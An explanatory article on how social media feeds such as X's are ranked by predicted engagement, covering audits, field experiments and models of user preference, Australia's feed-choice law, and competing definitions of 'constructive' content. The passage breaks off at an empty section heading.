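# Aligning recommendation algorithms with constructive goals of users and society

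## How feeds are ranked and what aligning them means

A recommender system, or ranking system, is software that picks items for a user and puts them in order, usually without a search query. Recommender systems arrange the home feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter). Most of them rank posts mainly by estimating how likely a person is to click on, like, reply to or keep watching each one, and put the posts with the most promising estimates at the top. The industry calls these reactions engagement. Researchers and platform staff have also tried to build feeds that favour constructive content, roughly posts that help people learn, reason or deal with disagreement. Making a ranking system serve such a goal is an alignment problem, because somebody has to decide what the feed is for and then get the software to rank accordingly.

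Early social media feeds put the newest post first and made no predictions, which made them easy to build and understand. According to Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?*, platforms moved on because the amount of material on a growing platform rises exponentially while a person's free time does not, so the newest post is less and less likely to be the most worthwhile one. Chronological ranking also gives anyone who wants a large audience a reason to post constantly to stay at the top.

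### One request, from start to finish

Suppose Dana opens the For You feed on X. X is a convenient example because it has published much of its code, first in 2023 and again in later releases. In *How Platform Recommenders Work*, Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022) pieced together the same basic sequence of steps for other large platforms from company blog posts, staff papers and leaked documents.

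The platform's moderation has already removed some rule-breaking posts from the pool for everyone. To choose posts for Dana, the software first looks up her recent likes, replies and shares and the accounts she follows, according to the notes to X's May 2026 code (X, 2026). It then gathers candidates from two places. It gets recent posts by accounts she follows from a fast in-memory store. To find posts by strangers, it turns Dana's history into a list of numbers, does the same for every post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. This step has to use little computation per post because the pool is enormous. YouTube's version cuts billions of videos down to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's *Recommendation systems overview*. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced X's 2025 code backwards from the finished timeline and put the number of posts gathered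 at about 1,700.

X's software removes many of those posts. It drops duplicates, Dana's own posts, posts she has already seen, posts from accounts she has blocked or muted, and posts containing a word she has muted. It also drops old posts, which in the 2025 code meant posts more than 48 hours old.

A neural network then estimates, for each remaining post, the probability that Dana will take each of fifteen actions, such as liking the post, replying, reposting it, clicking on it, lingering over it or following its author. The actions also include tapping "not interested" and muting, blocking or reporting the author or the post. The network learned from records of what people did with earlier posts, and its training rewarded only accurate estimates. It bases each post's estimates on that post and Dana's history, not on the other posts in the batch.

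### The value model

At this point each post has fifteen probabilities attached to it, and a feed needs a single order. The formula that turns the predictions into one score is the value model. In its basic form it is a weighted sum:

*S* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here each *p* is the predicted probability of one action, and each *w* is a weight that sets how much the platform counts that action. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives three of the weights from X's 2023 release: 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. It also reports that X cut the reply weight to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026. The table applies the formula to three invented posts that might reach Dana, using only these three actions and keeping the like and repost weights at their 2023 values.

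| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainer on the town's budget vote | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.275 | 0.19 |
| Photo of a neighbour's puppy | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.625 | 0.37 |
| Jibe at voters of the other party | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.745 | 0.32 |

For the jibe, the first score is 0.5 × 0.08 + 1.0 × 0.03 + 13.5 × 0.05 = 0.745. Dana is less likely to like the jibe than either of the other posts, but it ranks first because one reply counts for as much as 27 likes. If the reply weight is cut to 5.0, the puppy ranks first instead. Dana and the predictions about her are the same in both columns. Li and Gao distinguish between estimating how users will react, which is a forecasting task, and setting what each reaction is worth, which is a judgment by the platform. Someone who wants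 a different feed can argue about the weights without disputing the forecasts.

Weights can also be negative. Social Media Today listed X's penalties in August 2026 as −234 for a predicted report, −59 for a mute, −43 for "not interested" and −31 for a block. A like, by comparison, adds half a point. If there were a one in 400 chance that Dana would report the jibe, it would lose 0.585 points and drop below the budget explainer in either column.

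Such figures go out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted in discussing the 2023 release that platforms tend to adjust their weights often, and X had already changed its file once since publishing it. Sometimes outsiders cannot calculate such figures at all. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, all with a default of 0.0. The values X actually used were not in the release.

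Platforms choose their weights in different ways. Thorburn and colleagues report that YouTube leans towards watch time, that Facebook sets different weights for different users, and that Google and LinkedIn have used an algorithm to find the weights that do best on one overriding measure, such as whether users come back. Changing the interface can also require new weights, because if designers make the like button bigger, for example, more people press it and each press means less. Thorburn and colleagues add that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. The formula usually includes terms that lower a post's score if, for instance, a classifier (a model that labels or scores posts for some defined quality) estimates that the post is low-quality news or links to a page full of advertisements.

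Before Dana sees anything, X lowers the scores of further posts by an author already in the list and of posts by people she does not follow. With the default settings in the 2025 code, a post by someone Dana does not follow keeps three quarters of its score, and a reply keeps three quarters again, so a stranger's reply is left with about 56 per cent. The software then sorts the posts, takes the top ones, checks again for spam, gore and deleted posts, and inserts advertising. Other platforms also adjust the list as a whole. YouTube, for example, has experimented with a cap on how many similar videos can appear in any stretch of the feed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) points out that such variety may reduce engagement at first but make up for the loss later, because people tire of a repetitive feed.

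### Revealed and stated preference

The value model treats Dana's behaviour as evidence of what she wants. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. Her stated preference is what she says she wants when asked, for example in a survey that shows her a post and asks whether she would like to see more like it. The two can differ. Dana may answer jibes about politics every evening but say in a survey that she would rather see fewer of them. A tap on "not interested" falls somewhere in between, because it is recorded behaviour but also about as close as a feed usually comes to asking her.

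Platforms rely on revealed preference for a commercial reason. Cunningham (2023) argues in *Ranking by Engagement*, a note for the Integrity Institute, an association of people who work on platform safety, that companies want engagement only as a means to retention, meaning users who keep coming back over the long run. He reports that in experiments comparing engagement-ranked feeds with unranked ones, ranking typically raised the long-run number of daily users by 1 to 9 per cent and time spent by 10 to 99 per cent. When engagement and retention conflict, platforms tend to choose retention. When YouTube switched its target from clicks to watch time in 2012, clicks fell in the short term but retention rose in the long term, and YouTube kept the change.

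Companies also rank posts by predicted clicks for practical reasons. Predicting a click is a well-defined engineering problem with a record of success, while judging a post's quality is open-ended and exposes the company to accusations of political bias. Engineers often defend the practice on principle as well, arguing that people show what they want by what they click on and that overruling them is paternalistic.

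Critics of social media sometimes underestimate that defence. Platforms have tried asking users directly, but Cunningham says the answers often disappointed them, because users were fairly positive about material the platforms considered sensitive, such as nudity, bad language and hyper-partisan politics. Replacing clicks with surveys therefore does not guarantee a gentler feed. Clicks are still flawed evidence, though, because they record how appealing a post looked before the reader could know whether the article was true or worth the time. Cunningham compares this to selling apples by their looks, which would leave everyone with handsome, bland apples. The problem hardly arises for jokes and pictures, which people can see in full in the feed. Replies are even harder to interpret than clicks, since Dana may be answering the jibe because she enjoyed it or because it upset her.

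Both kinds of preference can also agree and still be a poor guide. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes a person with an eating disorder who seeks out dieting videos and says that she wants them. The paper leaves open whether it would be reasonable, or even obligatory, for a platform to go against her expressed wish if it can infer the disorder and research indicates that such videos make it worse. A recommender ought to respect her choices and look after her well-being, but in this case it cannot do both.

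### Aligned with whom?

Stray and colleagues describe alignment as the effort to make AI systems carry out the intentions of their designers and users, even though nobody can specify the right action for every case in advance. They add that a recommender has to serve users, the people who make the content, the platform and also non-users, who can still feel its effects. Calling a feed "aligned" therefore means little without specifying whom it is aligned with. A feed that reliably brings people back is well aligned with its operator, but it may or may not be aligned with a user like Dana, or with her neighbours.

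The UK riots in the summer of 2024 show how far these interests can diverge. After a knife attack on children in Southport, England, false claims spread online that the attacker was a Muslim immigrant or asylum seeker. Amnesty International (2025) describes hateful stories spreading on X as mobs attacked mosques, refugee shelters and Asian, Black and Muslim communities across several towns and cities.

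A user who opened X that week to find out what had happened could have read one accurate police statement and closed the app a minute later. X sells attention, so it does better in the short run if he stays, reads twenty furious posts and answers three. A family in one of the refugee shelters had an interest in as few people as possible seeing those posts, including people who wanted to read them. The family may not have had an account, in which case neither clicks nor user surveys would have recorded that interest.

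The sequence of events doesn't show how much of the violence X's ranking caused. Promoting furious posts also isn't always in the operator's interest. Sensitive material causes trouble with advertisers, app stores and regulators, and Cunningham notes that platforms will accept some loss of usage to have less of it. But the operator makes this trade for its own benefit, so it takes the family in the shelter into account only to the extent that their troubles affect the company.

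### What "intent" can mean

Discussions of what feeds should optimize for instead of predicted engagement often rely on the word "intent", which people use to mean three different things.

Aligning a feed can mean giving users what they want from it. In a search engine, users state at least part of what they want in the query. A feed has no query, so the platform must guess or ask, and the answer changes. For example, a user may want to unwind in the evening and to know the next morning whether the school is open.

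It can also mean what the author of a post seems to be trying to do, such as explain, amuse, sell or goad. Software can only infer this from the post and the account behind it, which X appears to be trying to do. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user called Mick read the code as it stood in early December 2026 and found labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. X says that predicted replies do not count towards the rank of a post with the reply label. In the invented example, the jibe would fall from first place to last, with 0.07 points. Mick could not confirm that X had switched on the final step, because that switch is not in the public code.

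Finally, "intent" can mean what the designer, or society, wants the feed to achieve. A town might want residents to understand a budget vote before it takes place. This purpose may differ from what the user came for and from what the author of any post had in mind. For example, a sincere person can pass on a dangerous rumour, and someone trying to provoke people can start a useful argument.

An intent-based filter, a working label rather than an established term, is a ranking rule that somebody writes based on the purpose a feed should serve instead of predicted engagement. "Intent" refers to that purpose. What users want can help set it, and what a post's author seems to be doing can serve as evidence when the rule is applied to the post. "Filter" is slightly loose, since the rule may only reorder posts without removing any. In Dana's feed, a rule written to help residents understand the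 budget vote would rank the explainer, which came last under both sets of weights, above the puppy and the jibe. That purpose doesn't determine whether the puppy should then come second or fifteenth.

One purpose designers may choose is to reduce affective polarization, the gap between a person's warmth towards their own political side and their warmth towards the other. Researchers often measure it with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own party 75 and the rival party 25 has a gap of 50 degrees.

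## What engagement ranking does to a feed, and whether chronological order is better

Before anyone redesigns a feed, someone should check whether it departs from what its users want. Dana's clicks and replies can't show this, because the ranking system learned from them and its rankings will tend to match them. An outside check needs a record of what the system showed people, a second list of posts ordered without the system, and the users' opinions of both.

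### An audit of Twitter

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports such a check, run on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. The researchers recruited 806 American adults who said they used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that covered the screen while it copied the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two lists mixed together in random order.

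Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in any feed. Earlier studies had found that emotional posts get more engagement, but many could not separate the effect of ranking from people's choices about whom to follow. Comparing the ranked tweets with the newest ones from followed accounts helps separate the two, because the newest tweets are roughly what people would see based on those choices alone.

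For every tweet, participants judged the author's emotions and reported their own. If the tweet was political, they also judged how partisan it was and whether its author was hostile to the other political side, and said whether it made them feel better or worse about their own side and about their opponents. Participants also answered a separate question about whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter. The table gives the main differences between the two lists in standard deviations, which measure how much the ratings vary among the chronological tweets.

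| What participants rated | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
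| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Anger stands out, and among political tweets alone the difference in expressed anger rises to 0.75. Anger was already common in the chronological list, where 52 per cent of political tweets expressed it, but the share was 62 per cent among those that Twitter's ranking chose. Hostility to the other side appeared in 38 per cent of political tweets in the chronological list and 46 per cent of those in the ranked one.

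The bottom two rows are the most direct evidence of what users want. Participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall, but they liked the ranked political tweets less than the political tweets they would have seen in date order. Twitter's own experiments had shown that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the platform. So for politics, people's stated preferences conflicted with their behaviour. Milli and colleagues had expected ranked tweets to leave people happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings bring users back. But readers reported more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness.

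Readers may misjudge an author's mood, so the researchers also had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 label the tweets, and its labels showed the same pattern. The sample is a bigger weakness, because 53 per cent of participants were under 35, compared with 33 per cent of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and participants leaned more Democratic. The audit also recorded how people felt right after reading a tweet, which leaves open whether the feeling lasted.

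### Re-ranking by what users said they wanted

The researchers then used people's answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. The resulting timelines contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than those ranked by Twitter, and were less partisan and less hostile.

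Almost all of the improvement, however, came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. Engagement ranking had shown people somewhat more tweets by their opponents than chronological order did (16 per cent of political tweets, against 11), and ranking by what people said they wanted removed those tweets. The new timeline did not significantly change how readers felt about either side.

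Other researchers had found the opposite pattern on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from people's own racial or religious group. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference that survives reflection, while some other group biases are closer to reflexes. They also caution that their result comes from a pool of twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement. People might welcome civil tweets from political opponents if the pool included any.

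When users' answers gave two tweets the same score, the researchers ranked the less hostile one higher instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without tilting the feed towards the reader's own side. But the tie-breaker reflects the researchers' judgment that hostility is bad, rather than a preference the users expressed.

### Feeds and people's values

A person's opinion of one tweet is a narrow measure of what they care about. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) started from people's general values instead. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and societal security, which are grouped into broader clusters. In September and October 2024, 715 American users of X reported their values and let a browser extension collect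 their For You and Following feeds. The sample was recruited to match the population on ethnicity, gender and party. A language model trained on human judgments then scored the values each post expressed.

The researchers looked only at posts from accounts a person already followed, and estimated which values made such a post more likely to reach the For You feed. X's ranking gave the strongest boost to the cluster of values that Schwartz calls conservation, a psychological category unrelated to party labels that covers following rules, keeping society secure and upholding tradition. The ranking demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. It also demoted the cluster called self-enhancement, so it did not simply reward selfishness.

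Epstein and colleagues then compared these results with what the participants themselves valued, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Participants' values matched the posts of the accounts they followed fairly well, at 0.30, but had a weak negative correlation with the values that the ranking promoted, at −0.15. This second correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a repeat of the study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Both rounds suggest that X's ranking worked against Democrats' values and was close to neutral on Republicans'. Democrats also rated the feed as suiting them less well than Republicans rated it as suiting themselves, but both groups overestimated how well it suited them.

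The researchers suspect that replies explain this. Over the next 24 hours, participants from both parties mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their values barely correlated with those of the posts they replied to (−0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans). Since X's 2023 weights favoured replies so heavily, a Democrat who argues with posts that offend her could cause the system to show her more of them, and each new argument would strengthen the effect.

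This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had 961 recorded reactions from 149 people, and only about 65 of the reactions (6.8 per cent) were replies. They say the mechanism still has to be tested in an experiment. The gap between the parties may also have a simpler cause. The paper describes one amplification figure for each value, and the researchers compared these figures with each participant's own ranking of the values. If X favours tradition and rule-following for everybody, and Republicans care more about those values than Democrats do, it will suit Republicans better even without a personal feedback loop.

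After the study came out in August 2026, Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed that the ranking had once favoured replies but said it no longer did. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier said X had known that angry replies were bringing people more of the same. The month before, X had multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, and Bier said this cut "ragebait" to about a tenth of its previous level. Bier's account fits the researchers' suspicion about replies, but it is a former executive's statement, not an experiment. If it is right, the study describes a formula that X has since changed.

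### Why people click on what they would not choose

Dana's behaviour doesn't match her survey answers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this can happen even on a platform run only to make her happy, though another possible explanation is that the company profits from her weakness.

They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest finishes it. The guest may have loved the chips, but he may also have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away before he ate any more. If the bowl had held salad, the host would probably be right to assume the guest wanted more, but he sees only an empty bowl in either case.

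Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as having an impulsive part and a reflective part, and treat the reflective part's judgment as what the user really wants. Suppose Dana opens the app and reads one post after another. While she is interested, each post is worth *v* to her on average. For each post she reads, she also gives up *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. After each post she is still interested with probability *q*, so her interest lasts 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average.

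If the impulsive part had no say, she would then close the app. But each post also has a probability *p* of hooking her, in which case she goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The paper calls this quality moreishness. Once her interest has run out, she gets nothing from further posts and still pays *W* for each, and she can leave only when a post fails to hook her. On average she reads *p*/(1 − *p*) of these extra posts. Putting the two stretches together gives:

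Length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Value of visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Dana also knows how she tends to behave. Before opening the app, she estimates what a visit will be worth and stays away if the estimate is negative. The table shows some invented cases in which *v* is 2 and *W* is 1.

| Dana's feed | *q* | *p* | Posts read | Value to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
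| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Posts that interest her for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Posts that are hard to stop reading | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Posts that are harder to stop reading | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Posts that are harder still to stop reading | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

She reads eight posts in two of these feeds. One has made her visit more worthwhile than it was at the start and the other has reduced its value by more than half, but a company that measures only the length of her visits will count both as equally successful. If it keeps changing the feed in the harmful direction, her visits grow to a maximum of ten posts, when *p* is five sixths, and are then worth nothing to her. If it goes any further, she deletes the app, and the company loses one of its most engaged users with no warning in its figures.

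Cunningham says companies ultimately care about retention, but they would not get much warning from tracking it either. In the model, Dana comes back as long as a visit is worth anything to her, so the value of a visit can fall from 5 to 1 without her leaving.

Moreishness is not always bad for Dana, because a gripping post may also be more enjoyable on reflection. Suppose that *v* starts at 2 and rises by 0.8 times *p*, so that more gripping posts are also better. Dana is then best off when *p* is 0.5 and a visit is worth 6, compared with 5 when nothing hooks her. The company's figures look best when *p* is about 0.9, where the visit is again worth nothing to her. Engagement is therefore a good guide to what benefits her only until *p* reaches 0.5. The length of her visits doesn't show where that point is, so the company would have to find it another way, such as by asking her.

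The model is theoretical and doesn't measure how much of a real feed is chips and how much is salad. It also assumes that the reflective Dana is the real one, which engineers and their critics still dispute. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, a 2023 experiment, gives some support for dividing her into two selves. It compared recommendations for what people actually wanted with recommendations for what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more, but they felt their time had been less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. Their enjoyment makes it harder to dismiss their clicks as simple mistakes.

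### Switching to chronological order

If ranking posts by predicted engagement causes the problems, the simplest remedy is to put the newest posts first. There is some support for this in the Twitter audit, where people preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those in the engagement-ranked feed and found them less hostile.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran a large experiment that replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some Facebook and Instagram users. According to Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, these users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content. The researchers, who followed people for up to three months, detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments on Meta's platforms that cut reshared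 posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertising did not change polarization either.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that such a test measures only the effect of removing the ranking. Removing it from people who have used it for years may do nothing, even if introducing it did a great deal. They could test both on X, where users in 2023 could choose between a ranked For You feed and a chronological Following feed. Working without the company's help, they recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people finished the study. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed, X's default, beforehand.

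Switching people from the chronological feed to the ranked one changed some of their opinions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration, inflation and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Most of the effect was among Republicans and independents. Switching people from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed none of these opinions. Neither switch changed affective polarization.

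The researchers captured the first hundred posts that several hundred participants would have seen in a chronological feed and in a ranked one. News organizations supplied about 27 per cent of posts in the chronological feed but only 11 per cent in the ranked feed, where political activists and entertainers took up more space. Conservative posts were about 20 per cent more likely to appear in the ranked feed, and liberal posts were about 3 per cent more likely to.

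People also started to follow accounts they came across in the ranked feed. Those who had switched to it were more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds would now contain a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who later turn the ranking off still follow the new accounts, so a chronological feed reflects earlier ranking and is not a clean baseline. Milli and colleagues also acknowledge this limitation in their own audit.

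Differences between the two groups weaken the comparison between switching the ranked feed on and switching it off. The people who switched it on for the experiment had deliberately avoided it before, and they were older, better educated and more interested in hard news than the other participants. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but the researchers could not rule out that people who like to control what they see may also react differently when they lose that control. The results also come from a single platform, during one summer and under one owner.

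This evidence makes it hard to argue that chronological order reduces hostility between political camps. The audit found that ranked tweets made people feel worse about the other side, but two experiments found that removing the ranking made no lasting difference. Both results can be true, because irritation at one tweet may fade within an hour, while people's warmth towards the parties is slow to change over a few weeks. Researchers have, however, shifted that warmth on X with a ranking designed to do so.

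Experiments on a few thousand users also cannot detect how ranking changes what people post. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, points out that ranking rewards some messages, and people learn from this which kinds of posts spread. Over time, this changes the supply of posts for everyone. A participant who switches to chronological order still reads posts written with the ranked feed in mind. If a whole country switched, people might write differently, and the benefits could be larger than the experiments suggest. But people trying to stay at the top of the feed could also post even more often.

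### Australia's feed-choice law

Australia may provide a larger test. In September 2026 its government unveiled a bill that would require platforms to show users a pop-up offering a way out of algorithmic feeds (Pearlman, 2026, *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*). The bill set fines of up to A$109 million. It reached Parliament in October and passed on 25 November, as part of a wider law that gives online services a duty of care towards their users. The communications minister announced a 12-month transition, so the choice should reach users in late 2027.

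According to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026), the plan that passed includes My Feed, My Way, which lets users choose to start on a feed of posts from accounts they follow every time they sign in. Anyone who does not choose it keeps the ranked feed. This is a narrower change than the switch to chronological defaults that some press reports have described. Most of the experts in Pearlman's report would have preferred ranking to be off until a user asks for it.

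Figures from X give their preference some support. Three quarters of the participants had been using the default feed, and those who had opted out were already heavier users of X and more interested in hard news. A pop-up is harder to overlook than a tab at the top of the screen, but if similar people respond to it, most of them will be users who were already managing their feeds.

Meta and other companies object to all such plans on the grounds that users claim to want a feed without algorithms and then use it less (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). The Meta experiments support this. On X, the drop in use among people who switched the ranking off was small, about 0.06 standard deviations, and could have been chance. Hutchinson asks whether less use would be such a bad thing. The potato-chip model shows why we can't tell from the companies' figures,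 since a shorter visit may mean that Dana found less to interest her or that she managed to stop when she wanted to.

If the pattern from X holds elsewhere, the law could do more for new users than for existing ones. Someone who has spent years on a ranked feed will bring to the new one the accounts that the ranking led them to follow. A new user can take up the offer before the ranking has influenced whom they follow.

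## Deciding what counts as constructive

Australia's law will let people leave an engagement-ranked feed, but it doesn't specify what platforms should rank by instead. Anyone building a constructive feed has to decide that before writing code, because raters need to know what to look for in a post and testers need to know what result to measure in the finished feed.

Stray and colleagues doubt that a platform can avoid deciding what counts as constructive by simply pushing harmful posts down. A rule against false stories can't be used to rank the many true ones, and a platform that stops optimizing for engagement still has to optimize for something. If X removed the jibe from Dana's feed, it would still have to rank the budget explainer and the puppy, and avoiding harm would be no reason to put either one first.

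### A list of values

To show what a recommender might aim for, Stray and colleagues compiled a list of 31 values, or things people consider important in life. They merged four earlier compilations, including a survey of AI ethics documents and a large user research project by the BBC, and added ideas from virtue ethics, the feminist ethic of care and African traditions that stress the bonds between people. They also added a few items on their own judgment to cover known problems such as polarization. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, surveyed about 40 people from its membership on a draft and discussed it with them at a workshop. The researchers then revised the list.

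The list ranges from usefulness and privacy to tradition and environmental sustainability, and "tolerance, constructive discourse" is a single entry. The researchers did not rank the values. They consulted people with a professional interest in recommenders, so the list is more useful for reminding designers what they might overlook than for showing what the public wants.

Many of the values conflict. Free expression can clash with safety when what some users post makes others feel threatened. What is good for an individual can also differ from what is good for society, and short-term benefits can conflict with long-term ones. In the week before the budget vote, the puppy will probably improve Dana's evening more than the explainer. The town benefits if she reads the explainer, and Dana may benefit too, but perhaps not for months. Stray and colleagues observe that individual values often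 operate on a shorter timescale than societal ones, so favoring short-term benefits tends to favor the individual over society. A team that judges its feed by users' daily satisfaction will keep showing posts like the puppy instead of the explainer.

### Five possible goals

Designers can mean quite different things by "constructive" content. The table lists five possible goals, illustrated with invented posts about a town budget that would cut bus services to pay for road repairs.

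| Goal | What the feed favours | Sample post |
|---|---|---|
| Informative or well-reasoned content | Specific points or good reasons that help readers understand the topic, without insult or provocation | "The budget cuts bus funding by a fifth. Page 12 shows that most of the savings go to road repairs." |
| Respectful disagreement | Posts on matters people argue about that do not draw abusive replies | "I'm voting no, though I see why people want the potholes fixed. Could we delay the new car park instead?" |
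| Support for democratic norms | Posts that do not encourage hostility to democracy or to political opponents | "My side lost the last budget vote, and the count was fair. Let's win this one." |
| Understanding between groups | Posts that help people relate to those on the other side of a divide | "I drive everywhere and never thought about the buses. Then my neighbour told me she takes the number 9 to dialysis." |
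| The user's long-term well-being | Posts that leave the reader more satisfied with life over months or years | "There's a budget workshop at the library on Thursday. Come and meet people from your street." |

The definition of well-reasoned content follows *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (Saltz, Jalan and Acosta, 2024). The researchers, from Google's Jigsaw unit, reordered the comments under two New York Times articles and showed them to 460 American news readers. Favouring personal stories made the comments under a restaurant guide seem more informative, but had no significant effect under a political opinion piece. Favouring curious questions worked well under the political piece, but readers of the restaurant guide complained that nobody was giving any information. A platform may therefore need different definitions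 for different subjects.

Seckin, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts*, identify respectful disagreement partly by the replies a post gets. Of the 1.4 million Reddit posts they studied, about 8 per cent were toxic, meaning they contained insults, slurs or similar language, but 53 per cent drew at least one toxic comment. Their figures imply that about three quarters of the toxic posts and about half of the others drew one, so politeness gives an author limited protection. Judging posts by their replies makes authors answerable for other people's behaviour. If strangers regularly abuse women who write about football, a feed that favours posts with calm replies will show fewer posts by those women.

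Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, took their definition of democratic norms from a measure of anti-democratic attitudes in political science. It has eight parts:

- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
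- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep one's distance from political opponents
- bias in judging politicized facts

A post ranks lower the more it promotes these attitudes. The measure covers only what to avoid, so a puppy photo scores as well as a defence of fair elections.

Researchers often use the term "bridging" for the goal of understanding between groups. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) points out that the divides in Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi differ, so different posts will bridge them. Showing people more of the other side isn't enough, and *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021) cautions that it can make polarization worse under some conditions.

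Long-term well-being is the goal most focused on the individual user and perhaps the hardest to define. Stray and colleagues found little agreement on what it means, and conflicting evidence on how social media affects it. A post's effect on well-being also depends on who reads it. The library workshop post may help a lonely neighbour but not Dana, so nobody can score it without knowing who will see it.

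These definitions can conflict even over word choice. Seckin and colleagues found that posts that avoided toxic replies tended to contain hedges such as "perhaps" and "I believe". But *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found less hedging in constructive comments, because their writers are willing to disagree openly.

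### Constructive and destructive conflict

None of these goals requires people to agree. Researchers who study conflict have long considered some conflict useful, and *The Algorithmic Management of Polarization and Violence on Social Media* applies their work to feeds. The essay draws on Morton Deutsch's 1969 distinction between constructive and destructive conflict. Destructive conflict tends to spread and escalate until it no longer depends on whatever started it. The parties rely less on persuasion and more on threats and deception. Each side also pressures its members to think alike, and militants take over from people willing to compromise.

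The political theorist Chantal Mouffe similarly distinguishes enemies, whom people want to destroy, from adversaries, whom they want to defeat but whose right to fight they accept. The essay combines these ideas, calling a conflict constructive if people disagree about issues while recognizing each other's dignity, and destructive if they have come to dislike and dehumanize each other as groups.

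Residents can be furious about the bus cuts and still have a constructive conflict, as long as they are arguing about buses. The conflict has become destructive if drivers and bus passengers despise each other so much that they would keep fighting after the council restored the service.

Anger therefore does not separate the two kinds. Societies improve and citizens hold the powerful to account partly through conflict, and people with a serious complaint are often angry. *Beyond Hate*, a 2026 paper on content moderation, draws a more useful distinction between incivility, a rude or dismissive tone, and intolerance, which threatens democracy or pluralism, for example by using stereotypes to disqualify a group. A resident who calls the budget idiotic is being uncivil, while one who politely writes that people from the east side of town should have no say in it is being intolerant. Software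 that detects only rudeness would demote the first post but not the second.

The same caution applies to the anger that the Twitter audit found in ranked tweets, since some of it may have been constructive.

### One post under two definitions

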